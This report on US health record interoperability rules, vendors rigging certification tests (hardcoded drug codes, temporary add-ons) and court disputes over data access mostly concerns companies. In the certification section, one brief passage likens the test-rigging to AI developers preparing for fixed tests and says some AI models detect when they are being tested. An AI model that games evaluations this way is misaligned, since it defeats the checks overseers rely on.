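ONC still refused to let hospitals and vendors vet patients' apps for privacy, but it allowed them to warn patients about an app's privacy practices if the warnings were accurate and even-handed.

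### Which objections held up

Later events supported part of the privacy objection, Epic's warning that health apps leak data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices many apps outside HIPAA, accused the period-tracking app Flo of sharing users' health information with companies such as Facebook and Google after promising to keep it private. It made a similar accusation against GoodRx, a drug discount company, in 2023. Neither company had obtained the data in question through the interface that ONC required, so these cases do not show that ONC's rule caused the leaks.

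The *Interoperability* page of the trade publication Healthcare Dive lists Epic's lawsuit against a health information network over alleged misuse of records, and one company's admission of improper sharing in an Epic case. This looks more like what Faulkner predicted, but the dispute concerns exchange between organisations, whereas the 2020 campaign focused on apps that patients choose.

The fear that Epic would lose its property has held up worst. Epic's share of hospital beds kept growing as the rule came into force, which probably would not have happened if the company had been forced to give away its most valuable secrets. The warnings about the cost and quality of care were too general to test, because the pandemic and inflation changed hospital costs far more than any software rule could have.

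Hospitals' complaint about the burden had some merit, at least where it concerned uncertainty. In 2023 ONC acknowledged that actors might face "a problematic level of uncertainty" about whether they could refuse demands for unusual, custom-built connections, and it added to the infeasibility exception in response.

### How the exceptions became grounds for refusal

The added condition, called "manner exception exhausted", was meant for a vendor that had offered reasonable ways to get the data to a requester who still insisted on another. The vendor could then refuse without proving that the request was impossible or too expensive.

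A vendor might stretch this condition in the following way. Suppose a company's app alerts doctors to dangerous laboratory results, and the company asks for a live feed that delivers each result as soon as the laboratory files it. The vendor already supplies such a feed to three partners, but it quotes a price the company can't afford, and the talks fail. The vendor then offers the standard FHIR interface, which the app would have to query repeatedly, and a nightly file. Neither is fast enough, so the company declines both.

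The vendor now argues that it has met the condition because it could not reach agreement on the requested route and offered two alternatives. It adds that three partners are not a "substantial number", and that they are not "similarly situated" to the newcomer because they helped to develop the feed. The regulation does not let the vendor base such a distinction on the newcomer being a competitor, but it does not rule out other grounds. An investigator might reject the vendor's argument, but the newcomer would have no product to sell while it waited for the investigation.

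In its HTI-5 proposal of December 2025, HHS described problems of much this kind. It was concerned that some actors claimed the condition without exploring terms or without offering two alternatives. It also thought that actors were using the words "same", "substantial number" and "similarly situated" to deny requesters access to APIs that others already had. It proposed to tighten each part of the test:

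| Part of the test | Current rule | December 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives the actor must offer | At least two | All three kinds listed in the manner exception |
| Access to compare with the request | The same access | Analogous access |
| Others who already have that access | A substantial number, similarly situated to the requester | Anyone at all |

Under the proposal, the vendor in the example would lose its excuse because it had given a similar feed to at least one partner. HHS also offered to delete the whole condition if commenters thought tightening it would not be enough.

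The other condition from 2023 covers requests from outsiders to change records as well as read them, for example by adding a note or deleting an entry. It lets a vendor refuse such requests unless they come from a healthcare provider whose data the vendor handles. Commenters warned ONC in 2023 that vendors would use this condition too broadly, but ONC adopted it anyway. Two years later, HHS described an "extremely acute" concern that EHR developers were using it to keep other companies' products away from hospitals that wanted them. Vendors could also exploit their freedom to check whether a request really came from the hospital.

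HHS proposed to remove this condition. It argued that the technology for safe two-way exchange had matured, and that vendors with real concerns could use other exceptions. For example, a vendor that suspects that an outsider's data is corrupt or attached to the wrong patient can use the preventing harm exception.

HHS also wanted to change the manner exception. It had assumed in 2020 that the two sides would bargain at arm's length, but a small software company has little bargaining power against the vendor that runs its customers' records. The proposal would therefore withdraw protection from agreements that were not at market rate, take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and "unconscionable" terms, such as a waiver of the right to report wrongdoing to the authorities. But when one vendor holds more than half the market, the market rate may already reflect its power. HHS recognised that the new terms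 might cause confusion, and suggested as an alternative that the fees and licensing exceptions should apply to every agreement. That would be easier to enforce, but it would end the freedom to negotiate that ONC had granted in 2020.

HHS also proposed removing the TEFCA exception, which lets an actor insist on using TEFCA even when the requester asked for another route. It would also state in the definitions of "access" and "use" that these terms include access by software bots and autonomous AI systems, which HHS maintained they always had. On its reading, a vendor that opens an API to people can't call the same request infeasible because an AI agent makes it.

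The evidence of abuse is good enough to justify clearer wording in the rule, but it does not show how often vendors refuse in bad faith. HHS drew on public comments, questions to its inquiry portal and conversations with the industry. It gave no count of cases and named no vendor, and much of its language was tentative. Many of the people who complained wanted access for their own products. Even so, commenters had predicted the misuse before the conditions took effect, and the wording plainly permits the arguments that HHS described.

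### The decision to wait

The proposal would relax certification criteria for vendors but tighten the exceptions to the information blocking ban. The law firm McDermott advised in a client alert, *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions*, that the changes would leave actors fewer grounds to deny requests. HHS expected them to strengthen its ability to enforce the ban.

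The docket drew 305 comments on the rule as a whole. The EHR Association objected to the information blocking changes, and there were reasonable grounds for doing so. If a single existing recipient is enough to defeat the exception, a vendor that tries out a new connection with one hospital may find it harder to refuse everyone else who asks for it, which could discourage pilots. Software that writes to a medical record can also injure a patient in a way that read-only software usually can't. HHS answered that vendors could still claim infeasibility under the circumstances, but that would return them to the case-by-case judgement whose uncertainty had led ONC to add the "exhausted" condition.

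In October 2026 HHS finalised the relief and put off the limits. The final rule amends the regulations on certification and TEFCA, but not Part 171. HHS also dropped a sentence about addressing "reported misuse and abuse" of the exceptions from the rule's summary. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) described the final version as a significant retreat from the proposal. The EHR Association credited ONC with taking its objections seriously.

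ONC can still use guidance to explain how it reads the regulation. Around the time of the proposal, it issued answers to common questions about automated access and several of the exceptions, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). But guidance can't remove a condition from the regulation, so a vendor that supplies a live feed to three partners can still argue that three is not a substantial number.

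## eClinicalWorks and software built to pass the test

In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the leading sellers of EHR software to American doctors, agreed to a $155 million settlement over Justice Department accusations that it had prepared its software to pass ONC's certification test without building everything the criteria required. Customers may not find out for years that certified software lacks a function its certificate covers, whereas a company that is refused a connection by a vendor knows about the refusal and can complain.

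### How certification testing worked

The laboratories and certification bodies that ONC uses are private organisations. Wilson's *Complaint for Violation of the False Claims Act* (2017), a lawsuit against another vendor, Viztek, describes how they qualified. A testing laboratory needed accreditation from a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A certification body needed accreditation from the American National Standards Institute, a private organisation that ONC had chosen. Each then applied to ONC for authorisation. One company could do both jobs if it kept them separate, and the vendor chose and paid the company.

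The vendor stated in writing that its product met the criteria. A tester then led the vendor through test scripts, which listed every step, and watched on site or over a shared screen. The certification body based its decision on the test results and the vendor's statement.

ONC required every laboratory to use the same test scripts and published them in advance, to treat vendors alike and show developers what to build. But each script covered only a sample of what a criterion required. For example, software had to record a patient's preferred language from a long international list, but the test used only a few languages, and the vendor could look up which ones. The certification body relied on the vendor's good faith for everything outside the sample.

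### Sixteen drug codes

The 2014 edition of the criteria required electronic prescriptions to use RxNorm, a standard vocabulary with a code for each drug, formulation and dose. The codes let a pharmacy's computer identify exactly what the doctor ordered. According to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2017), eClinicalWorks learned from the published script that the tester would ask for sixteen drugs. Its developers hardcoded those sixteen codes, typing them directly into the software used for the test instead of connecting it to the full RxNorm database. The company received its certificate in July 2013.

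In real use, the software sent other kinds of drug codes, and some were wrong. A business partner warned eClinicalWorks in 2014 and 2015 that the descriptions on some prescriptions did not match the drug codes. The company later told customers that such a mismatch could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength.

The certification body retested the product in May 2015 using the same script and the same sixteen drugs, and the software passed again. If the tester had picked a drug outside that list on the day, the product would probably have failed.

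The complaint also alleged failures in functions that matter to anyone who needs to examine a system from outside:

- **Audit logs.** eClinicalWorks told its certification body that its logs covered every addition, deletion and change to patient records. In fact, they sometimes showed a doctor creating an order for a scan when the doctor had only modified one, and they did not reliably record deletions. The company had acknowledged errors of this kind as early as 2009.
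- **Data export.** Certified software had to export summaries for all of a practice's patients in one action, but this product could not. One employee wrote that he didn't think the company wanted "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data". The certification body did find this failure, in spring 2015.
- **Safety checks.** If a doctor customised the strength or form of a drug, the software could stop checking it for dangerous interactions. Some orders for scans also disappeared from screens that doctors used to follow them up.

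Another error inflated customers' results under the federal payment programme. Practices had to report how often they gave patients a summary after a visit, but the software counted each patient only once, no matter how many visits they made. An auditor checking one practice noticed this in July 2012. An eClinicalWorks employee then wrote in an internal email that the company had known about the error "for a long time".

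### Who noticed, and what harm they alleged

KFF Health News' *Death By 1,000 Clicks* (2019) traces the federal investigation partly to the death of Annette Monachelli, a 47-year-old Vermont woman who saw her doctor about severe headaches in late 2012. The government alleged that the doctor ordered a head scan through eClinicalWorks but the software never transmitted the order. Monachelli died of a brain aneurysm two months later. Owen Foster, a federal lawyer assigned to defend the malpractice case that followed, looked into the software and found complaints from customers around the country.

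The other source was Brendan Delaney, whom New York City had hired to help install the software at the Rikers Island jail complex. He reported that the system listed discontinued drugs as current, omitted prescribed ones, and sometimes showed one patient's medicines beside another patient's notes. He counted 1,884 laboratory tests whose results never arrived. Delaney later said that the city's health department had been indifferent to the problems, according to Siwicki's *eClinicalWorks whistleblower*.

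KFF Health News dates Delaney's first claim to 2011, but he did not file the Vermont suit, which led to the settlement, until May 2015. That suit concerned bugs and other faults. The account of the sixteen codes comes from the government's complaint, which also quotes the company's internal messages. It seems that users noticed the faults, and investigators who could obtain company records found out how the software had passed the test.

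### What the company paid and what it admitted

The government sued under the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly causes a false claim for federal money. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowing, so the government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud. It can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. By November 2016, 39,480 healthcare providers using the software had told Medicare and Medicaid that they met the conditions for incentive payments. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks had caused these providers to make false statements unknowingly.

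eClinicalWorks and its three founders became jointly liable for $154.92 million, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* (2017). A developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The settlement also covered an allegation that the company had paid customers to recommend its product. Delaney received about $30 million as the whistleblower's share of the government's recovery under the Act.

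eClinicalWorks disputed the allegations and said it had settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of litigation, according to Health Data Management's *OIG puts EHR vendors on notice in wake of eClinicalWorks settlement*. No court decided whether they were true. But some of the underlying facts were hardly in doubt. In December 2016, after learning of the investigation, the company told HHS that its prescriptions had not included RxNorm codes before August of that year. The settlement left open whether it had set out to deceive the tester, and whether its software had injured anyone.

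The company also had to sign a five-year agreement with the HHS Office of Inspector General. The *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2017) required eClinicalWorks to give existing customers free upgrades and move their data to another vendor without penalty if they asked within a year. The company could no longer stop customers from discussing the software's faults, a restriction found in many vendors' contracts.

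The agreement also gave an outside examiner far more access than a certification tester had. eClinicalWorks had to hire a software quality organisation approved by OIG and let it see code, complaint records and internal reviews. The organisation could interview staff without their supervisors or the company's lawyers present. It reported to both OIG and the company every six months, and OIG settled disputes over its recommendations. The company could require a confidentiality agreement, but not one that kept anything from OIG. Although the company paid the organisation, only OIG could dismiss it at will, and the two could have no other business relationship until at least six months after the agreement ended. These terms are probably the most useful precedent in the case for AI auditing, because they gave the examiner deep access and limited the company's power over it. But the government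 obtained them from one company, as part of a fraud settlement.

The agreement had some force, since eClinicalWorks paid a $132,500 penalty for reporting patient safety issues late, as the law firm Mintz's *A Tale of Two False Claims Act Settlements Involving EHR Vendors* (2019) notes. The penalty was small compared with the $155 million the company had just agreed to pay.

### Three more vendors

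Prosecutors soon made similar allegations against other companies.

| Vendor | Settlement | How it allegedly passed | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | $155 million (2017) | Typed in only the drug codes on the test | A customer's technician and a malpractice case |
| Greenway Health | $57.25 million (2019) | Modified the test version so that it seemed to use the required clinical vocabulary | Apparently the prosecutors' own inquiry |
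| Viztek | $500,000 (2020) | Switched between versions and altered the software during breaks | The vendor's own project manager |
| NextGen Healthcare | $31 million (2023) | Put missing functions in a temporary add-on | Two nurses who used the software |

Greenway also knew that an older version of its product miscalculated one of the figures that customers had to report, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million* (2019). The company allegedly did not fix the error so that its customers would keep receiving federal payments.

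The NextGen case shows a subtler method than hardcoding. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023) alleges that the company, hurrying to get its certificate before competitors did, put functions that its main product lacked into a temporary version of a separate program, used that version for the test, and never sold it. One manager later wrote, "It was always hacked to pass." NextGen left the program off a standard form on which vendors were supposed to list any additional software used in testing. Its managers reasoned that they were submitting only the main product for certification.

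When the main product went on sale, customers could not use it by itself to record most vital signs. NextGen then obtained certificates for three later versions without a new test by stating that it had made no changes that harmed the certified functions. Investigators could not determine exactly what the temporary program had done because NextGen had not kept it. A rule requiring the tester to keep a copy of the software it tests would have solved that problem.

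Greenway settled without admitting wrongdoing. NextGen denied breaking the law (HIT Consultant, 2023). Konica Minolta, which had bought Viztek, settled before any court had decided the claims. In a separate case, three more whistleblowers accused eClinicalWorks of obtaining certification by fraud (*Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC*, U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia).

The misconduct clearly went beyond one firm, but we can't tell from these cases how common cheating was. More than 700 companies sold EHR software, and most never faced such a case. But the federal prosecutor's office in Vermont, one of the smallest states, handled the eClinicalWorks, Greenway and NextGen cases, and by July 2023 it had resolved five investigations of EHR companies, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*. That one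 office handled so many suggests that others might have found more if they had looked.

### Why the tests did not catch it

John Halamka, who chaired the committee that helped set the standards, defended the certification process in KFF Health News' *Electronic Health Records Creating A 'New Era' Of Health Care Fraud* (2019). He argued that its only problem was assuming that vendors would take part in good faith and sell the same product they had certified. That assumption was risky, because a vendor stood to lose sales if it failed or finished late. Frank Poggio, who had worked in health technology for 45 years, told KFF Health News that the tests were superficial and easy to game.

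A tester can publish its method and still make answers hard to prepare by choosing the drugs, languages or patients on the day of the test. ONC's scripts fixed both the method and these details in advance, so a vendor could prepare the answers without building the function. AI developers could prepare for a fixed test in the same way, and some AI models can detect a test without anyone programming them to.

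Because vendors chose and paid their testers, a strict laboratory risked losing business to a lenient one. The best evidence that this mattered comes from Wilson, the Viztek project manager, who operated the computer during the company's test. She alleges that the product often failed the same script five or six times in a row, and that the tester allowed unlimited breaks in which developers altered the software. After one break, the tester noticed that the version number on the screen had changed and told the team to use a single version, but she still passed the product on that part of the test. Wilson believed the tester had raised concerns with a supervisor and been told to continue.

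*New Jersey Electronic Health Records Company to Pay $500,000* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2020) announced the Viztek settlement but made no finding against the testing company. In the eClinicalWorks, Greenway and NextGen cases, the government treated the testers as victims of deception. A more independent tester using the same scripts might therefore have missed the cheating too.

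Because the tests were weak, detection depended largely on people who used or built the software, and on the False Claims Act, which gave them a reason to come forward. The South Carolina prison nurses who sued NextGen received $5.58 million. But the process was slow. NextGen obtained its certificate in March 2013, the nurses sued in November 2018, and the company settled in July 2023.

The Act applied only because doctors and hospitals used the certificate to claim federal money. If a company in another industry rigged a test that no federal payment depended on, neither the government nor a whistleblower could sue it under the Act, however dangerous its product was.

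### Checks after certification

ONC began strengthening its checks before the eClinicalWorks settlement became public. Its 2015 certification rule required certification bodies to inspect a random sample of products each year at the sites where customers used them. In October 2016 ONC gave itself the power to review products directly, for example when a fault might endanger patients, and to oversee testing laboratories. Inspecting a product in a doctor's office could have exposed the missing drug codes, but repeating the laboratory script could not.

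In September 2017, four months after the settlement, ONC stopped enforcing the random inspections so that certification bodies could concentrate on complaints. It also let vendors declare their own compliance with more than half of the criteria. The 2020 rule made random inspections optional but introduced real-world testing by vendors.

There is little evidence on whether the remaining checks worked. KFF Health News reported in December 2019 that ONC had withdrawn certification from about 100 products, most of them from tiny companies with few or no users, and that another 132 needed corrections. A study in *JAMA* that month found that 40% of the products ONC had singled out for review had flaws that could harm patients. That rate can't be applied to all products because ONC had picked these for scrutiny, but reviews after certification did find serious problems. Raj Ratwani, who co-wrote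 the study, said there was no way to know how many of the flaws vendors had fixed.

ONC was still reluctant to decertify a large vendor. It estimated that losing one could cost a healthcare provider from $33,000 to $650 million. eClinicalWorks and Greenway kept selling their software under outside oversight, and most of their customers stayed, even though the settlements let customers take their data elsewhere without penalty.

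## Court disputes over who may connect

A vendor whose software passes every test can still refuse to connect to a particular company, and it may have a good reason. Since 2024, American courts have had to judge such reasons. In one case, judges concluded that a vendor's stated security concerns were probably a pretext for hurting a competitor. In another, a company admitted that it had obtained medical records by falsely claiming to treat the patients.

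### Real Time's bots and PointClickCare's puzzles

Real Time Medical Systems, a Maryland company, makes software that checks nursing home residents' records for early signs of illness. A small change in weight or bowel movements can precede a crisis such as sepsis, and busy staff may miss it. The software alerts them and suggests treatment. About 1,400 of the 1,700 facilities that use it keep their records with PointClickCare, a vendor that serves more than half of American nursing homes.

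In *Real Time Medical Systems, Inc. v. PointClickCare Technologies, Inc.*, Wynn (2025) describes how the relationship between the two companies broke down. Wynn wrote for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Maryland.

The nursing homes gave Real Time usernames and passwords, which its bots (programs that operate software as a person would) used to log in and download reports. Doing this by hand would have taken 450 people working around the clock. Roughly 70% to 75% of the data came from a customisable report of bedside observations, such as a patient's use of a feeding tube. PointClickCare also had an interface for the data on ONC's standard list, but it carried less than 30% of what Real Time needed. A vendor can therefore offer the standard interface and still leave an outside company dependent on bots.

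Real Time had used bots since March 2014, and PointClickCare did not object for about eight years. In November 2022, PointClickCare introduced CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block bots by asking users to read distorted text. Real Time set up a team to solve them by hand so its bots could continue. In October 2023, PointClickCare began showing suspected bot accounts images that even people could not read, and it locked the accounts that failed. Nursing homes could reset the accounts, but the system soon locked them again. By early November, Real Time had lost access at more than 700 facilities.

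The restrictions changed as the relationship between the companies changed:

| Period | Relations between the companies | PointClickCare's treatment of the bots |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to October 2022 | From about 2020 PointClickCare considers a competing product, then starts buying Real Time's rivals | No objection |
| November 2022 | Both compete that year for a Maryland contract, which Real Time wins | Readable CAPTCHAs |
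| May to September 2023 | Merger talks, in which Real Time shares its methods, finances and customer information | Readable CAPTCHAs |
| October 2023 | Real Time learns that PointClickCare will not buy it | Unreadable CAPTCHAs and lockouts |
| February to mid-May 2024 | Real Time has sued | Lockouts nearly stop |
| Later in May 2024 | The lawsuit continues | Lockouts return, at more than 600 facilities |
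| June 2024 | Real Time has asked for an injunction | PointClickCare pauses the unreadable images for Real Time |

Real Time looked for another way to get the data. PointClickCare offered its commercial API, but the standard contract banned any product that PointClickCare, in its "sole discretion", considered directly competitive. Real Time believed it would be in breach as soon as it signed. ONC's rules ban such terms for certified APIs.

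Engineers from both companies then found a better solution, in which Real Time would use the API, PointClickCare would export the missing data separately, and Real Time would no longer need its bots. The engineers had built about a third of the connection when PointClickCare stopped discussing the plan, and in December 2023 it refused to go ahead. Two Real Time witnesses testified that PointClickCare executives had told them PointClickCare could outcompete Real Time without collaborating. PointClickCare denied this but gave no other explanation for ending the talks.

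### Why the three exceptions failed

PointClickCare conceded that unsolvable CAPTCHAs and lockouts were information blocking unless an exception covered them. It relied on the exceptions for security, system performance and manner. The trial judge, Paula Xinis, held that the company had to prove an exception applied, and the appeals court agreed. The ruling matters because a vendor holds most of the evidence about its own security and performance. If Real Time had needed to disprove the exceptions, PointClickCare could have gained from keeping poor records.

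The security exception requires a specific risk, and PointClickCare did not name one. It argued that the danger from outside bots was "an obvious point that should not require documentation". Its executives knew of no breach that Real Time had caused, and Real Time held the highest security certification available for health data. The court noted that human users could download as much as bots. PointClickCare could have asked Real Time or the nursing homes which accounts belonged to Real Time, and checked with them when it saw unusually large downloads.

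PointClickCare also had little evidence that the bots slowed its system. Its two graphs dated from April 2023, six months before the lockouts, and showed heavy use by accounts a customer had linked to Real Time. One executive described a crash that affected 10,000 patients, but he gave no date or documents and didn't mention it at the hearing. The company had no evidence that its system ran faster after Real Time twice halved its downloads, or after the lockouts began. The bots may have slowed the system at times, and the court left PointClickCare free to prove it later.

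Both exceptions also require a vendor to treat users consistently. The same executive testified that PointClickCare put accounts on its watch list when they made at least ten times as many requests as a normal user, or about 5,000 to 10,000 a day. Yet one of the company's own exhibits showed an account that exceeded 5,000 a day for more than six months before the company listed it. PointClickCare often locked Real Time's accounts within days or weeks.

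The manner exception depended on the meaning of "cannot" in the condition that a vendor "cannot reach agreeable terms" on the requested route. PointClickCare argued that it met this condition simply because the two sides had not agreed. Wynn rejected that reading because any vendor could then qualify by refusing to negotiate. The vendor must make some reasonable effort and be able to explain why the talks failed. The court also held that offering the standard 30% did not excuse PointClickCare from supplying the other 70%.

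The judges found strong support for inferring that PointClickCare's stated reasons were a cover for harming a competitor. They relied heavily on the timing and on the company's failure to explain why it had abandoned a plan that would have eliminated the bots.

### A federal ban enforced through state law

The Cures Act does not let a company sue over information blocking. It leaves enforcement to OIG, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Real Time therefore sued under Maryland's law of unfair competition, which judges have developed case by case. That law covers harm to another business by fraud, trickery or "unfair methods of any sort".

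Real Time argued that PointClickCare had a legal duty under the Cures Act, and that breaking that duty to damage a competitor is evidence of an unfair method. The Fourth Circuit accepted this argument because Real Time had a real claim under state law and used the federal violation to support part of it. A plaintiff may not use a state claim merely as a way to bring a federal claim that Congress did not allow.

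Hospitals and record vendors supported PointClickCare in a joint brief, reproduced in the American Hospital Association's *Amicus Brief* (2024). They argued that companies need one common understanding of the ban, which federal enforcement would best provide. Wynn called their concern about predictability genuine. But the Act refers to access authorised under state law, and the court saw no sign that Congress meant to stop states from providing a remedy.

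A federal court in California had reached a similar conclusion in June 2024, in a dispute between the software companies Intus Care and RTZ. It held that a Cures Act violation could count as the wrongful act needed for a state-law claim of interference with business. C&M Health Law's *Recent Federal Cases on Information Blocking Violations* (2025) treats the two decisions as a guide to future cases in state courts.

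This way of enforcing the ban has limits. State laws differ, and unfair competition law mainly protects businesses. It suits a company about to lose its customers far better than a researcher or patient group that wants to examine records. Researchers and patient groups also could not easily pay for a long lawsuit.

The Real Time ruling is also provisional. Xinis issued a preliminary injunction in July 2024, and the Fourth Circuit upheld it on 12 March 2025. Both courts decided that Real Time was likely to win, but neither made a final finding that PointClickCare broke the law. The injunction bars PointClickCare from using unsolvable CAPTCHAs but allows ordinary ones. On 23 April 2025 the full appeals court refused to rehear the case, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *PointClickCare Denied En Banc Hearing to Overturn PI* (2025).

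Back in the trial court, PointClickCare asked the judge in June 2025 to dismiss the case. It accused Real Time of using "dangerous bots" to extract data for free, according to Fierce Healthcare's *PointClickCare files to dismiss RTMS' information blocking lawsuit*. The complaint about payment is not very convincing, since Real Time had offered to pay for the API and the export. PointClickCare has a better argument about contracts. Its agreements required nursing homes to keep their users from running bots that extract data or slow the system, although this requirement was subject to the Cures Act. At the appeal hearing, one judge asked why Real Time's access was not a breach "every single time", according to *The Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare Casebook*, a running account of the case by the newsletter writer healthapiguy.

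The same writer thinks the ruling gives vendors a reason to build fuller APIs, because a vendor can monitor and charge for an API more easily than it can control bots. That seems right, and a vendor that offered a good alternative would also have a much stronger defence than PointClickCare had.

### How a stated purpose opens a record

Real Time used logins from its nursing home customers, so PointClickCare could have asked the homes whether they had authorised this. On a national exchange network, the organisation that requests a record may never have dealt with the hospital that holds it.

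Two frameworks govern most of the exchange at issue in the later lawsuits. Carequality is a private framework that connects record vendors and networks. TEFCA, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement, is the federal equivalent. A clinic that joins either one through an intermediary can request a new patient's records from hospitals across the country. The request identifies the patient and states a purpose, such as treatment. If a hospital's software finds a match, it can send the records without anyone at the hospital reading the request.

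"Treatment" is an especially powerful reason to give when requesting a record, because HIPAA lets healthcare providers share records for treatment without the patient's written permission. This makes sense when a patient arrives at an emergency department unconscious. But the hospital has to trust that the requester is treating the patient, so someone who lies about it can get the record just as easily. Lawyers looking for clients and companies selling data have obvious reasons to want these records.

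### Particle Health's antitrust suit

Particle Health, a startup, connects other companies to exchange networks. In 2024 Epic complained to Carequality that some of Particle's customers were claiming to need records for treatment when they wanted them for something else, and Epic stopped answering some of those customers' requests. Particle sued in a New York federal court that September. It alleges that Epic used its influence over Carequality to block Particle's access and hold back competition in "payer platforms", software that gives health insurers access to records. MedCity News' *Judge Advances Particle Health's Antitrust Lawsuit Against Epic* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against Epic to get this far.

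On 5 September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed some of Particle's claims against Epic and let others proceed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025), the surviving claims include monopolisation, attempted monopolisation, using a monopoly in one market to gain power in another, and interference with Particle's contracts. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Particle has not yet proved any of them.

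Epic emphasised a different part of the ruling, telling Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*) that the court had called the corrective action plan Carequality imposed on Particle "entirely reasonable". The two parts of the ruling are compatible, since Carequality may have had good grounds to discipline Particle and Epic may also have used the dispute to weaken a competitor. A dominant company's report of a rival's misconduct can be true even if the company has a commercial motive for making it.

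### Epic's suit against Health Gorilla

In January 2026 Epic became the plaintiff, suing Health Gorilla and several other companies in a California federal court alongside three health systems and OCHIN, a health technology provider. Health Gorilla is an intermediary that connects its clients to both Carequality and TEFCA. The plaintiffs allege that these clients obtained nearly 300,000 patients' records by claiming to provide treatment, then marketed the records to lawyers seeking people to join mass lawsuits. Their claims include fraud, breach of contract and violations of federal computer misuse law, according to The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*.

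TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* gives the example of RavillaMed, which presents itself as a chronic illness manager. Epic alleges that RavillaMed took more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 that October, but sent far fewer back. A clinic that treated so many patients would normally produce records of its own. The complaint also describes fictitious websites, fake provider identification numbers and clinically useless documents that made it look as if someone was treating the patients. It alleges that when one company was exposed, the people behind it set up another.

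Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing. It says that it suspended the connections and began an investigation as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns, and that Epic built the lawsuit on information Health Gorilla had volunteered. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the networks' own procedures should settle the dispute, as MedCity News' *Health Gorilla Calls Epic Lawsuit 'Attack on Interoperability' in Motion to Dismiss* reports. A network can usually suspend a member faster than a court can decide a case. But Particle's suit rests on the allegation that Epic has too much influence over one such network, so that network's procedures may not satisfy both sides.

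One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, agreed to a judgment against it on 13 March. Epic's *Defendant GuardDog Telehealth Admits to Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) quotes the filing, in which GuardDog admitted that it had planned to manage chronic illness and monitor patients remotely, but that this "did not happen". Throughout its existence, its business was requesting and summarising medical records and giving them to law firms. A predecessor company had also supplied records to law firms from 2022 to 2024.

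The court's order permanently bars GuardDog from requesting records through Carequality or TEFCA and requires it to delete those it obtained. The order does not affect the claims against the other defendants (Bloomberg Law, *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access*, 2026).

GuardDog also said in the filing that it believed Health Gorilla knew what GuardDog was doing. Health Gorilla replied that GuardDog never claimed to have told it about any use other than treatment. It added that GuardDog had refused to cooperate when Health Gorilla tried to investigate, according to Health Exec's *Telehealth company admits to sharing medical records with law firms*.

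Days later the two companies issued a joint statement. GuardDog's co-owner, Justine Hanna, now said that its services had always been for treatment, even when it sent records to law firms, and that the patients had signed authorisations. This is hard to reconcile with the court filing. If the patients did sign, they may have suffered less harm, but preparing a summary for a lawyer still isn't treatment.

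Epic had accused another defendant, SelfRx, of retrieving more than 100,000 records, but by June it was dropping its claims, according to Olsen (2026) in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*. SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records. The Sequoia Project still lists the case as pending, with GuardDog under a permanent injunction and SelfRx out of the suit. The accusations against Health Gorilla and the remaining companies are unproven.

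### Who checks the requester

PointClickCare and Epic both argued that they were protecting patients' data. The evidence so far suggests that PointClickCare was using the argument as a pretext, while GuardDog's admission shows that Epic was complaining about a real abuse. Any right of access, whether to health records or to AI systems, therefore needs someone to test the gatekeeper's reasons for denying access and someone to vet applicants. Letting a gatekeeper vet applicants it competes with is risky.

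TEFCA leaves much of the vetting to intermediaries. ONC oversees the framework and in 2019 chose The Sequoia Project, a non-profit, to coordinate it. Below them are the Qualified Health Information Networks (QHINs), such as Health Gorilla. Hospitals, clinics and technology companies join through a QHIN, sometimes by way of another company. The QHIN must vet the participants it brings in and ensure they use the framework for legitimate purposes. A hospital that receives a request relies on this vetting because it could not investigate every clinic in the country itself.

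A QHIN's participants are also its clients, so it has the same reason to be lenient in vetting them as the certification laboratories had. Much of the harm from poor vetting falls on the hospitals whose records leak, and some have already had to file data breach reports.

Checks at the time of joining also miss some abuses. A QHIN can look up a provider's identification number in a public register, which should expose an invented number but doesn't show whether a real company treats anyone. Health Gorilla says it held 21 recorded meetings with GuardDog, in which GuardDog described its services as treatment. If so, asking the company repeatedly was not enough without also checking what it did with the records.

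Monitoring a company after it joins can reveal more. RavillaMed allegedly took thousands of records and returned few. A network could look for that pattern automatically, although a dishonest company can respond by uploading junk. A stronger check would be to ask a sample of patients whether the company had treated them.

Healthcare Dive reported that ONC introduced new oversight of TEFCA in early 2026, around the time of Epic's lawsuit. The GuardDog order shows that a court can also permanently remove an abuser from the networks. But if Epic is right that the people behind exposed companies form new ones, banning a company will achieve little unless the QHINs also check who owns and runs new applicants.

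## Complaints, penalties and measured results, 2021 to 2026

Real Time had to rely on state law because only the federal government can enforce the information blocking ban directly. As of early December 2026, ten years after the Cures Act, HHS does not appear to have announced any fines or withdrawn any certificates for information blocking. Yet surveys suggest that blocking has become less common.

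### Nine years from the ban to the first notices

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Congress bans information blocking |
| April 2021 | The ban takes effect |
| June 2023 | HHS finalises the rule on fines for vendors and networks |
| September 2023 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation become available |
| Mid-2024 | Medicare penalties for healthcare providers become available |
| September 2025 | HHS announces that enforcement is now a priority |
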